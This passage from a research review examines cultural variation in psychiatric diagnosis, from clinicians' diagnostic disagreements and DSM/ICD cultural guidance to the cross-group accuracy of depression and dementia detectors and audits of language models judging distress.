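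Hall's comparison is more direct because it compares two versions of one treatment, whereas Cuijpers compared trials that differed in many other ways. But a benefit from adaptation would not show that the disorder differs between cultures. Patients may attend more sessions or speak more freely when the therapist uses their language and understands their family obligations.

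## How clinicians diagnose across cultures, and what the manuals advise

A diagnosis depends on the clinician as well as the patient. Two psychiatrists can watch the same interview and diagnose different disorders. When each country or group has its own doctors, these disagreements can look like differences between the patients.

### New York and London around 1970

In the 1960s, American state hospitals recorded far more schizophrenia and far less manic depression among their new patients than English hospitals did. The US–UK Diagnostic Project investigated whether this was because the patients differed or because psychiatrists in the two countries diagnosed them differently. Its researchers gave newly admitted patients aged 20 to 59 in both countries the same semi-structured interview, then compared their own diagnoses with those of the hospitals.

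In the main comparison, hospital doctors diagnosed schizophrenia in 62% of the New York patients and 34% of the London patients. The project's psychiatrists diagnosed it in 29% and 35%, respectively. Most of the gap in the official statistics therefore came from how broadly New York psychiatrists used the diagnosis.

The team also showed videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries. The audiences disagreed strongly about some of the patients. For one, 69% of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia and only 2% of the British did. The American concept of schizophrenia included some of what British psychiatrists called depression, and much of what they called mania, neurosis or personality disorder. Psychiatrists trained in America gave more weight to psychotic symptoms and less to changes in mood.

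In an earlier comparison of one hospital in each country, Cooper and colleagues (1969) found that a common method brought the diagnoses closer together but left some real clinical differences between the patients. The project's interview came from London and its concept of schizophrenia was close to the British one, so its diagnoses were bound to match those of the London hospitals better. That match therefore does not show that the London diagnoses were right. A team using the American concept might have concluded that British psychiatrists were missing cases.

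These disagreements encouraged psychiatrists to write explicit rules. Researchers in St. Louis published a set in 1972, and DSM-III adopted the approach for the whole manual in 1980. DSM-III also narrowed the American definition of schizophrenia by requiring clinicians to establish six months of illness and rule out a mood disorder.

Clinicians in different cities can agree on a diagnosis when they follow explicit rules, but the rules may still set the wrong threshold. Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) quotes Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, on why depression requires five symptoms: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". Rules also cannot ensure that a clinician asks about every symptom or believes the answers.

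### Schizophrenia in Black and white Americans

American clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black people than in white people. van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, pooled 19 estimates and found that the odds of the diagnosis were 2.07 times as high for Black people (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 2.61). The individual estimates ranged from no excess to five times the odds. The pooled figure is not adjusted for income or other differences between the groups.

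The psychiatrist Stephen Strakowski told the New York Amsterdam News (2025) that the gap is "mostly misdiagnosis based on race bias", much of it unconscious. For example, a clinician might see a guarded Black patient as paranoid, or take a denial of symptoms as a lack of insight.

Clinicians may also miss mood symptoms. Severe depression and mania can both cause voices and delusions, and the DSM allows a diagnosis of schizophrenia only when a mood disorder does not explain the psychosis. A clinician who stops asking after hearing about the voices can therefore mistake psychotic depression for schizophrenia. Several American studies have found that Black patients are more likely than white patients with similar symptoms to be diagnosed with schizophrenia rather than a mood disorder. A patient misdiagnosed this way may take antipsychotic drugs for years and never try lithium or an antidepressant.

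If bias and missed mood symptoms explained the whole gap, structured interviews should close most of it, because the interviewer has to ask everyone about mood. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) compared 41 studies that used ordinary assessments with 14 that used structured interviews. The odds ratio was 2.43 with ordinary assessments and 1.77 with structured interviews. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, so structured interviews may have removed a good part of the gap or none of it, but they evidently did not remove all of it. In the newer review, all seven studies that compared Black and white people using research instruments also found more schizophrenia among the Black participants.

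A structured interview is an imperfect test of bias because the interviewer can usually see the patient's race and still has to judge whether a suspicion amounts to a delusion. Many studies also recruited patients in hospitals, where other clinicians had already decided whom to admit.

Evidence from outside the clinic suggests that some of the difference in risk is real. In national surveys of 16,423 people, which did not rely on clinicians' diagnoses, 15.3% of Black respondents and 9.7% of white respondents reported psychotic experiences, such as hearing a voice that others could not hear. Another study followed the children of women who had received prenatal care and found that the Black children were more than twice as likely to be diagnosed with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder at some point in their lives.

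Across all the studies of psychotic symptoms and experiences, Black participants scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher than white participants. The paper's summary gives this difference as 0.10, but in the detailed results 0.10 is the difference between Black and Asian participants. Even 0.24 is small, and some of it may come from the questions. On one screening questionnaire, Black people who were not at high risk of psychosis scored at least as high as people who were. Someone who has often faced discrimination may have good reason to say that other people are watching them.

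A real difference in psychosis risk between groups can have causes other than culture or genes. Van der Ven and colleagues point to discrimination, trauma, poor neighbourhoods and complications at birth, all of which could raise the risk. Among Latino Americans, immigrants reported fewer psychotic experiences than people born in the United States. Living there may add to the risk, and healthier people may also be more likely to emigrate.

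A large household survey in the 1980s, by contrast, found similar rates of schizophrenia across racial groups. But household surveys miss people in hospitals, prisons and shelters, and find few cases of a disorder this rare. The most likely explanation is that Black Americans have a somewhat higher risk of psychosis and that clinicians exaggerate it by overlooking mood disorders. The gap persists in structured interviews, which is hard to reconcile with Strakowski's view that it is "mostly" due to bias, unless those interviews share much of that bias.

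### Second opinions in Montreal

A clinic can also check its diagnoses by learning more about the patient's background. Adeponle and colleagues (2012), in *Using the Cultural Formulation to Resolve Uncertainty in Diagnoses of Psychosis*, reviewed ten years of records from a cultural consultation service in Montreal. Clinicians referred patients there when they were unsure of a diagnosis or thought culture was complicating treatment. A psychiatrist or psychologist interviewed the patient, often with an interpreter and a "culture broker" who knew the patient's community. The team then discussed the case and settled on a diagnosis.

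| Diagnosis on referral | Patients | Changed by the service |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic disorder | 70 | 34 (49%) to a non-psychotic disorder |
| Other disorder | 253 | 12 (5%) to a psychotic disorder |

The percentages make the imbalance look larger than it was, because most patients arrived without a psychotic diagnosis. Nearly three times as many patients had their diagnosis changed away from psychosis as towards it. Of the 34 patients, 13 received a new diagnosis of major depression (four of them with psychotic features), seven of post-traumatic stress disorder and five of adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event. The team found no disorder in two cases.

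Most of these changes involved vague diagnoses. The service changed the diagnosis in 26 of the 37 referrals for "psychosis not otherwise specified", a label for cases that do not clearly fit a particular disorder, but in only four of the 26 referrals for schizophrenia. The referring doctors had often been unsure, so the results are only weak evidence that clinicians confidently mistake other conditions for schizophrenia.

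Patients who had been in Canada for ten years or less were more likely to lose a psychotic diagnosis. Black patients were less likely than others to lose one, the opposite of what the American research would predict. Adeponle and colleagues suggest that the referring doctors may already have been cautious about diagnosing psychosis in Black patients. The Black patients in Montreal were also mostly recent migrants from Africa and the Caribbean, whose experience of psychiatry may have differed from that of Black Americans.

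The new diagnoses were not necessarily better. Nobody followed the patients to see which diagnosis held up, and the team knew the referring clinician's diagnosis. The service also gave patients interpreters and more time, and several professionals discussed their cases. Any of these could have changed a diagnosis even without information about culture.

### What DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 add to the criteria

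The Montreal team worked from an outline that the American Psychiatric Association had added to the DSM in 1994. The outline listed four topics for clinicians to consider: the patient's cultural identity, the patient's explanation of the illness, stresses and supports, and the relationship between patient and clinician. It did not include questions to ask, so DSM-5 introduced the Cultural Formulation Interview in 2013, with 16 questions for the patient, a version for relatives or friends, and 12 optional modules on particular subjects or groups.

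The clinician begins the main interview by asking patients to describe the problem in their own words, including how they would describe it to family or friends, what troubles them most about it, and what might be causing it. Later questions cover what makes the problem better or worse, which parts of the patient's background matter, how the patient has coped, what has hindered treatment, and what help would be most useful. The last question is about possible misunderstandings between patient and clinician. During the interview, a woman who comes in with headaches might mention for the first time that she is sad, or that she lost her job when a factory closed.

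The interview is meant for every patient, not just migrants or minorities. Even when doctor and patient are both white, they may have different ideas about illness.

DSM-5-TR also describes "cultural concepts of distress", which it divides into three kinds:

- syndromes, in which symptoms occur together in a particular group
- idioms of distress
- explanations, or what people believe causes the distress

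The same word can name a syndrome, express distress or explain a problem. In English, "depression" can refer to a syndrome, a bad mood ("I'm so depressed") or the reason someone stopped going to work. The DSM's glossary describes ten cultural concepts of distress, including *kufungisisa*, *khyâl* attacks and *shenjing shuairuo*, and lists the disorders that each resembles. These entries help a clinician understand what a patient means before deciding whether any disorder is present. They are not diagnoses and have no criteria of their own.

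The chapters on individual disorders add notes on culture. The schizophrenia chapter, for example, warns that clinicians are more likely to misdiagnose African Americans who have mood disorders as having schizophrenia.

ICD-11 has similar notes under the heading "culture-related features" but no standard interview to go with them. The notes describe how a disorder might look in patients from cultures the clinician doesn't know well. According to the note on panic disorder, for example, Cambodian patients may emphasize dizziness or a sore neck because they associate these with *khyâl*.

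Both manuals use the same criteria for everyone. This approach can help when patients hold back symptoms or doctors misread them. But patients with neither low mood nor loss of interest still don't meet the criteria for major depression, however well their clinician understands them.

### Does the Cultural Formulation Interview change anything?

The best test of the interview's effect on diagnosis took place at three clinics in a part of Stockholm where about half the residents have roots outside the Nordic countries. In *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice*, Wallin, Galanti and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned new patients to the usual assessment, either alone or with the interview added. The analysis covered the 256 who agreed to take part.

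| Diagnosis after assessment | With the interview | Usual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive disorder | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Anxiety disorder | 28.4% | 28.7% |
| More than one disorder | 20.1% | 23.8% |
| No definite diagnosis yet | 26.9% | 23.8% |

All of these differences could be due to chance. Among the 103 patients whose native language was not Swedish, clinicians diagnosed depression in 42.1% of those who had the interview and 26.1% of those who did not. One would expect the interview to help this group most, but even this difference was not statistically significant. The only significant result was that native Swedish speakers who had the interview were less likely to receive more than one diagnosis. Wallin and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and one such result among a dozen comparisons could easily be due to chance.

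Different clinicians assessed the two groups, so their habits may also have affected the results. The trial measured whether diagnoses changed, not whether they became more accurate. It also did not analyse psychosis, so it cannot confirm or contradict the findings from Montreal.

There is even less evidence that the interview helps patients recover. Silvius, Antezana and Ghane (2024), in *Symptom vs context*, describe small studies in which the interview seemed to help communication. In one, patients and clinicians in Mexico said it built trust. Larger studies of its effect on treatment were still under way.

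Clinicians also seldom use the interview. In 2017, the largest mental health provider in the Netherlands, where Silvius and colleagues work, made it part of every first assessment. The provider added the 16 questions to its electronic records and offered an online course of about an hour, but clinicians conducted the interview in only 13.2% of first assessments.

When the team surveyed 770 clinicians, 150 replied. About two thirds of them said they used the interview, far more than the records suggest. Those who replied may have been unusually interested in it, or they may have counted asking a few of the questions as using it. Even so, only 7% thought it clearly added something to the assessment, and 60% thought it was useful only with patients from ethnic minorities. One complained of concentrating so hard on the questions that they lost contact with the patient.

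In the DSM-5 field trials, by contrast, clinicians asked each question at least 87% of the time. Clinicians in a trial have training and know somebody is checking, so the Dutch figure is probably a better guide to ordinary practice.

Lack of time may not be the only obstacle. Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar (2026), in *Culture hidden in plain sight*, reanalysed clinicians' accounts of using the interview. They found that clinicians often listened carefully to patients talking about money worries and duties to their families, then wondered what this had to do with culture. Clinicians who expect culture to mean spirits or unusual customs will not recognize it in an ordinary conversation about family or money.

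### China's own manual

China wrote its own criteria. The Chinese Society of Psychiatry produced its first classification in 1979 and published the third edition of the *Chinese Classification of Mental Disorders* in 2001. Most of the third edition closely followed ICD-10, but it left out some Western categories and added about 40 diagnoses related to culture. One was for disturbances that people attributed to practising *qigong*, a Chinese system of breathing and movement. Many Chinese psychiatrists found the manual simpler than the translated ICD-10, which had long sentences and awkward terms.

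The manual's 1995 edition listed five groups of symptoms for neurasthenia (weakness, emotional trouble, over-excitement, nervous pain and poor sleep) and required any three for a diagnosis. A patient with headaches, insomnia and irritability could therefore qualify without having either core symptom of depression.

A national manual can recognize complaints that an international one leaves out, but it makes patients harder to compare across countries. Its criteria also need the same evidence of validity that Kleinman asked of the DSM.

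Chinese psychiatrists have moved towards the ICD. By 2014 more of them used ICD-10 than either the Chinese manual or the DSM, and in 2018 the Chinese health authorities told hospitals to adopt ICD-11. ICD-11 dropped neurasthenia, which ICD-10 had included. Some patients who would once have been diagnosed with neurasthenia may now be diagnosed with depression, anxiety or bodily distress disorder, ICD-11's diagnosis for people preoccupied with distressing physical symptoms. A rise in recorded depression in China could therefore come partly from the change of manual.

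### Proposals for the next DSM

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the future of the DSM. According to the association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), its committee proposes renaming the book the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. A full assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur in many disorders. Culture would come under circumstances, along with income, housing and the patient's ability to function. The proposals include no publication date for the new edition.

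Maria Oquendo, the psychiatrist who chairs the committee, gave an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn psychiatrist is helping shape the field’s guide* (2026). In Puerto Rico, where she comes from, people may hear a dead relative talking at night. A clinician could mistake this for a hallucination, though it is normal there and in many other cultures.

Psychiatric Times describes three ways the committee might include social and cultural factors. Clinicians could ask about them at the first appointment, or use them to decide who needs extra help. They could also adjust for risk, so that if two patients met the same criteria, the one under more social pressure would get more intensive care. The subcommittee behind these ideas worries that they could become a checklist, as some of the Dutch clinicians felt the Cultural Formulation Interview had.

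All three options concern what a clinician does in addition to applying the criteria. None would add crying or social isolation to the symptoms of depression, though people in many countries mention both. Roberto Lewis-Fernández, who has worked on the DSM's cultural material, considers worldwide variation in symptoms an unresolved problem for the next edition. In *Fundamental questions for the future of the DSM*, he argues that since 1980 the manual has put agreement between clinicians ahead of validity for particular places and people.

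Critics with experience of mental illness want psychiatry to go further and accept other ways of understanding distress alongside its own. In *Revising the DSM-VI*, a group from eight countries, including India, Peru and Zimbabwe, warns that the revision could strengthen a mainly biological view of distress and neglect its social, spiritual and political sides.

American insurers and courts rely on the DSM, so changing its criteria would affect more than diagnosis. A new symptom list for depression, for example, could change who qualifies for treatment, including people whose current diagnosis fits them well. Oquendo says that a change with a big impact would need an extremely strong rationale.

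## Detectors that use text, speech and faces

Clinicians can misjudge patients whose background differs from their own, and detection software can make similar errors with people unlike those it was trained on. To build a detector, developers collect posts, recordings or videos, usually from a few hundred people or more, with a label for each person, such as a PHQ-9 score. They turn this material into numbers, such as how often someone writes "I", how much their pitch varies or how far the corners of their mouth move. They then fit a statistical model that combines these numbers to reproduce the labels as closely as possible, and test it on people left out of the training. These people usually come from the same group as those used in training, so a good result is weak evidence that the detector will work for people outside that group.

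### Black and white Facebook users

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examined two collections of tweets used to train depression detectors. White users were over-represented in both, and the training part of the smaller collection had no Hispanic men. Detectors performed worse for under-represented groups, but the imbalance in the data did not fully explain why. The researchers also had to infer users' race with software, mainly from the words in the tweets, and had so few minority users that they put them all in one group.

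In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems. They recruited Americans who stated their own race, completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook status updates. The team matched 434 Black participants with 434 white ones by age and gender. The two groups had written similar amounts, with medians of about 12,600 and 14,300 words.

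Many earlier studies had linked depression to frequent use of "I", which psychologists take as a sign of dwelling on oneself. Use of "I" rose with the severity of depression among the white participants but not among the Black participants. The Black participants used "I" more overall, but their use varied from person to person about as much as the white participants' did, so a lack of variation cannot explain the result. Of the 23 groups of words for negative emotions that the team also examined, five were linked to depression only in the white participants, including words about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging.

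Rai and colleagues then trained one detector on each group and tested each on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| Detector trained on | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a prediction explains. The detector trained on white users explained about 15% of the variation in severity among white users, but both detectors explained less than 2% among Black users. A second version, built on the language model BERT, showed the same pattern with slightly lower figures.

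A shortage of Black users in the training data can't be the whole problem, because a detector trained only on Black users was no better for them. It was trained on as many people as the white-trained detector and nearly as much text. Its correlation was higher among white users (0.204) than among Black users (0.126), though that gap could be due to chance. The gap between 0.392 and 0.126 is too large to be due to chance.

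Under-representation could still be part of the cause. A sample of 434 people is small for this kind of work, and a much larger one might reveal weaker signs of depression in Black users' posts. The detectors also relied on groups of words from an earlier collection of Facebook posts, which may itself have been unbalanced.

The study leaves several other explanations open. Depression may not show in what Black users write on Facebook, or it may show in ways the team did not examine, such as other kinds of words. In speech, it might show in tone or speed. Black users may also be more guarded about low mood in front of friends and relatives. To explain the result about "I", Rai and colleagues suggest that white Americans tend to think of themselves as independent individuals, while Black Americans combine this view of the self with another. They did not measure how participants saw themselves.

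The labels could also be at fault if the PHQ-9 is less accurate for Black people, but Rai and colleagues cite studies in which it worked the same way across racial groups. Uniform under-reporting would not produce this result, because the correlations would stay the same if every Black participant scored three points too low.

Everyone lived in the same country and wrote in English on the same website, so neither language nor platform is an obvious explanation. But race is a poor stand-in for culture, and the team matched participants only on age and gender. The groups may have differed in income, education or who read their posts, so the team's claim that the matching rules out other variables is too strong.

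Transcripts of interviews give a similar but much less certain result. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, found that a detector did worse for Black and Hispanic participants than for white ones. Only nine Black and three Hispanic participants were depressed, so missing one more of those three would lower the detector's sensitivity for Hispanic participants by 33 percentage points.

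### English-language posts from other countries

*Quantifying and Understanding Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) was an early comparison of language across countries. On Twitter, users in India and South Africa wrote less candidly about their mental health than Western users and expressed less negative emotion. The team did not test whether a detector would miss these users.

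In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained depression detectors on two standard collections of tweets and tested them on 531 users in seven countries where English is an official or business language. About half of these users had written something like "I'm depressed", and human readers had judged that they meant it. The team removed such phrases before running the detectors.

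The table shows the results for the detector that found the most depressed users. The last column follows from the published figures.

| Country | Depressed users in the test | Share of them flagged | Share of flagged users who were depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45 | 95% | 58% |
| Australia | 31 | 93% | 55% |
| United States | 64 | 84% | 52% |
| South Africa | 35 | 71% | 63% |
| India | 19 | 68% | 72% |
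| Nigeria | 15 | 33% | 71% |
| Philippines | 58 | 31% | 69% |

Overall, the detector flagged 90% of depressed users in the three richer countries and 48% in the other four. Ali and colleagues also tried three other detectors, which all flagged a smaller share of depressed users in those four countries, by 28 to 59 percentage points. They conclude that such detectors do not work equally well around the world.

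But the detector in the table found so many depressed users in the richer countries partly because it flagged nearly everyone there. In the United States, 52% of the users it flagged were depressed, hardly better than picking at random, since about half the sample was depressed. In India it missed more depressed users but raised far fewer false alarms. Much of this detector's gap between countries may therefore come from its cut-off, the score above which it flags a user. A single cut-off will flag more people in a group whose ordinary posts score high. Setting a separate cut-off for each country could narrow the gap without retraining the detector.

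The samples from single countries are also too small to support firm conclusions. Ali and colleagues report that every detector performed poorly in Nigeria and India, but the one in the table had a better balance in India than in the United States. In Nigeria, it found five of 15 depressed users, and finding two more would have raised its sensitivity from 33% to 47%.

Everyone in this test used the same platform, so platform differences within the test cannot explain the gap, but language might. Some Nigerian and Filipino users switched between English and another language within a post, and the team found that a detector had misclassified some of these posts. The search phrases may also have missed people who disclose depression in other words. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of culture from those of language.

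*Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media* (Rai, Shelat and colleagues, 2024) compared Reddit posts by 1,200 users in India with posts by 1,200 users elsewhere, about 95% of whom were in Western countries. All had posted in the site's forums about mental health. The Indian users more often asked for advice and wrote about exams, college and family. The Western users wrote more about symptoms, diagnoses and drugs, and their use of "I" stood out more. They were also more likely to mention pain or sickness, the opposite of what one would expect if Indians mainly expressed distress as physical symptoms.

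Software could recognize the Indian users from their language fairly well. But phrases such as "from India" reveal where someone lives, not their mood, so this result doesn't show that a depression detector would fail on them. The test was also partly circular, because the team had decided who lived in India using a program that considers word choice, among other things. Nobody in the study had a diagnosis or a questionnaire score, so the team could not measure how accurately a detector finds depression in either group.

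Both groups wrote in English on Reddit, and the team matched them on estimated age and gender. But young Indians who discuss their mental health in English on an American website are an unusual part of India's population. Two psychologists who practise in India reviewed 109 topics typical of the Indian users, and 44% were topics that neither considered common among Indian patients.

### When the platform changes too

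Studies that compare languages usually compare different websites too. In *MATCHA*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1.8 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, by users with an interest in one of seven disorders and by a control group. They compared depression, bipolar disorder, generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder in these posts and in a collection of English tweets.

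For each disorder, the team identified which of 73 kinds of words people with the disorder used more or less often than the control group on the same platform. By this measure, depressed people on Weibo were more like Weibo users with other disorders than like depressed people on Twitter, the opposite of what we would expect if depression affected language in the same way everywhere. The same was broadly true of the hours when people posted, the symptoms they mentioned and the events in their lives.

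Culture is one possible reason, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate it from language, platform or how they found the users. On Weibo they started from forums devoted to each disorder, while the existing Twitter collection came from a search for tweets in which people reported having a disorder. The team also had to use different software to identify symptoms in Chinese and in English.

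Some of the similarity between disorders on Weibo may come from the method. The team compared every disorder with the same control group, which they found by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "hot pot". Anything unusual about these control users would affect all the comparisons and make the disorders look alike. Some people also belonged to more than one disorder group.

A change of platform can make a detector perform much worse, even when the language stays the same. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained detectors on one collection of English posts and tested them on others from Reddit and Twitter. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random case than to a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC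 fell from about 0.98 on the original collection to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter. If the new posts had come from another country, researchers might well have attributed the drop to culture.

The labels changed along with the platform, however. On Twitter, for example, any post that expressed sadness counted as a case of depression, so the detectors were being tested on a different task from the one they were trained for. The posts were also shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the original collection. Further training on a few hundred posts from the new platform raised the AUC by 0.22 on average. In the Facebook study, by contrast, training on examples from the target group did not improve detection for Black users.

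### Speech in Mandarin, and pitch

Detectors that analyze the sound of speech rather than the words can still be affected by the language spoken. Many rely partly on pitch, because depressed people tend to speak in a flatter voice. English and Italian speakers can let their pitch go flat and still be understood, but in Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words, so *ma* can mean "mother" or "horse" depending on its tone. Even a very depressed Mandarin speaker has to keep varying their pitch, and a detector trained on English could misclassify their voice as lively.

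*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a likely reason why detectors fail between tonal and non-tonal languages. It cites a detector trained on English speakers that was right only 48.72% of the time in Mandarin. Other researchers have had more success moving detectors between German, Hungarian and Italian. None of the three is tonal, and Hungarian is unrelated to the other two, so a common origin can't explain the better results. The explanation is plausible, but recordings in different languages usually also differ in equipment, tasks and patients. A direct test would be to remove pitch from the English detector and see whether it did better in Mandarin.

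In its own experiment, the team took a method first used on Italian speech and trained it afresh on 52 Mandarin speakers, 23 of them depressed. The experiment therefore did not test whether a detector trained in one language works in another. The team reports an average F1 score between 82% and 85%, depending on what the speakers were talking about. F1 combines the share of depressed people a detector finds with the share of flagged people who are depressed.

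Tao and colleagues present this as strong evidence that the method generalizes across languages. It does suggest that developers can use the same method to build detectors for Italian and Mandarin. But the experiment doesn't show whether a detector trained on Italians would recognize depression in a Mandarin speaker, or how culture would affect the result. The sample is also small, with only about ten people in each round of testing.

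### Healthy people whom software classed as impaired

In the United Kingdom, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) tested a speech detector for dementia and mild cognitive impairment, a milder loss of memory or thinking. For *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, they recorded people answering a virtual interviewer's 14 questions in English. Some spoke only English, while others also spoke Somali, Chinese or a language common among British South Asians, such as Urdu or Punjabi.

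Among healthy people in the test, the software wrongly classed 29 of 219 monolingual speakers (13.2%) as impaired, compared with 67 of 202 multilingual speakers (33.2%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate was at least 28% in each of the four multilingual groups.

Before testing the software on part of a multilingual group, the team trained it on the rest of that group, all of whom were healthy, so it could have learned that their way of speaking was not a sign of dementia. But the training data also included 974 monolingual speakers, who probably outweighed the 40 or so from each multilingual group.

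Language is the most likely cause of the gap, which was clearest in software that analysed transcripts and on questions that tested memory, verbal fluency and reading aloud. Producing words quickly is harder in a second language, even for someone with an excellent memory. Poor transcription was probably not the main cause, since transcription error rates did not differ significantly between monolingual and multilingual speakers.

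Cultural differences in what people talked about may have contributed. When asked about recent news and their schooldays, South Asian participants often mentioned places such as Pakistan and Lahore. Place names were also typical of people with dementia, while healthy monolingual speakers were more likely to name British prime ministers. A detector could learn to treat knowledge of British politics as a sign of health, though the team did not test whether this one had.

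The recording conditions also differed, as some multilingual participants answered in community centres, with background noise and a helper nearby. If noise had caused the false alarms, software that used only sound should have been affected most. That software showed no significant gap when the team trained it on their own recordings, but it did when they trained it on an older public collection.

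Nobody knows how well the software would detect dementia in multilingual speakers. None of the impaired multilingual speakers had enough English to complete the questions, so the team could not include them, and the people who most need the test may be unable to take it.

### German and American faces

Detectors that use faces don't need translation, but people may show emotion differently in different countries. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) compared videos from a German trial with videos of American interviews. The trial had 256 participants, half of them depressed according to a structured clinical interview. They viewed emotional words and videos of themselves on a phone, then did exercises, some of which involved deliberately changing their expression. The 275 Americans talked to a virtual interviewer and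 were counted as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8.

Software measured movements of the facial muscles, head and eyes. The team then trained detectors on the German videos and tested them on 56 Americans, 17 of whom were depressed. The best of seven versions had an AUC of 0.70, and the others ranged from 0.55 to 0.67. A detector trained on other Americans had an AUC of 0.58. So training on German faces worked at least as well as training on American ones, which would be surprising if culture were the main obstacle. With only 56 people in the test, though, the difference between 0.70 and 0.58 could easily be due to chance.

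The detectors mostly failed to predict how severe the depression was. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, those trained on German faces reached at most 0.21 for the Americans. The one trained on Americans reached only 0.08 for Americans, so predictions were poor even when the training and test data came from the same country.

One detector trained on Americans got a perfect AUC of 1.00 on Germans, but that test included at most 13 people. When the team tested Germans from all parts of the trial together, the AUC was 0.57.

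Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on how closely the recording situations match. They argue that quietly watching a phone resembles listening to an interviewer more than doing facial exercises does, and the version that reached 0.70 used recordings of people watching. The same Germans did both activities, so culture stayed constant in this comparison. But versions that used the exercises reached 0.67 and 0.66, too close to 0.70 to rank the versions with so few people, and the best prediction of severity also came from an exercise.

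The German and American videos differed in country, language, activity and method of diagnosis. The study therefore cannot show that the recording situation matters more than culture, although it gives good reason to suspect that the situation matters. Filming Germans in the American interview would help to separate the two. Germany and the United States are also both rich Western countries, so even a clean comparison would not show how well a detector trained in either would work in Nigeria or rural China.

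## Large language models asked to judge distress

A large language model is software trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Unlike the detectors in the previous section, these models don't need labelled examples of depression. Anyone can give one a person's words and a prompt (an instruction) such as "rate how depressed this person is".

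Developers who train a depression detector can say whose posts it learned from and what counted as depression. A language model's standard for distress is harder to trace because it comes from the model's training text, later training towards answers its developer prefers, and the prompt. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes how Anthropic does this later training for its model, Claude. Anthropic rewards responses to suicidal users that it considers appropriate, based on people's stated preferences and its own idea of Claude's character, and the same model then answers users in different countries.

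Models apply the DSM unevenly. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) tested them on 24,750 invented cases based on DSM-5 criteria. They did well when a case read like a medical summary and much worse when patients described themselves in fragmented everyday language. The test did not vary patients' culture, but a complaint of "tension" from a man in Dhaka is probably even further from the manual's wording.

### Choosing symptoms by nationality

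Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West*, tested whether models associate bodily symptoms with Asian patients. They described a person with depression as American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian, and asked each model to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five of them bodily. They used GPT-4o and four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and a version of DeepSeek R1. Newer models have superseded all five.

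The team expected more bodily symptoms for the three Asian nationalities. With English prompts, they found this in only three of 30 combinations of model, prompt and number of choices. If nationality had made no difference, the expected pattern would still have appeared about half the time by chance, so most combinations must have shown the opposite pattern or identical answers. The differences were mostly tiny.

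The models' answers depended much less on nationality than on a fixed tendency to choose certain symptoms. The models chose fatigue and low mood in about 60% of answers and loss of interest in 39%. They almost never chose suicidal thoughts, perhaps because their safety training discourages the subject.

The team then wrote the prompts about Asian patients in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. The results moved in the expected direction in 15 of the 30 combinations, as would be expected by chance if language made no difference, and the average change was close to zero. Sakai and colleagues describe this as a partial improvement, but only DeepSeek improved significantly. Because the prompts about Western patients stayed in English, any change might reflect how well a model handles Hindi, for example, rather than what it has learned about Indian patients.

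A model probably should not aim to match the expected pattern. The comparison of Changsha and Toronto showed that the contrast between Asian and Western patients depends on how researchers ask about symptoms. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge this, but still suggest that chatbots could emphasize bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries and psychological ones for Western users. A chatbot that did this might ask a Chinese woman about her headaches but not her mood.

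The models' fixed preferences arguably fit the evidence better than the stereotype does. In their worldwide review, Haroz and colleagues found that low mood and fatigue were among the three most common features of depression in both Western and non-Western populations. A more useful test would give a model statements from patients who mention only headaches, and check whether it asks about sadness regardless of their nationality.

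### When a model blames someone's identity

In the newest of these audits, models did use a stereotype to explain people's distress. For *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected 1,307 social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness, after removing any that mentioned the writer's identity. They then added one sentence to the start of each post, such as "I'm Black", "I'm an immigrant", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher". They tested six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which are newer than the models in the other audits.

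The added sentence made little difference to safety. Each model recognized suicide risk and offered crisis resources about equally often for marginalized and majority identities. But the models differed greatly from one another. Phi-4-mini recognized the risk in about 50% of responses and Gemini in at least 96%.

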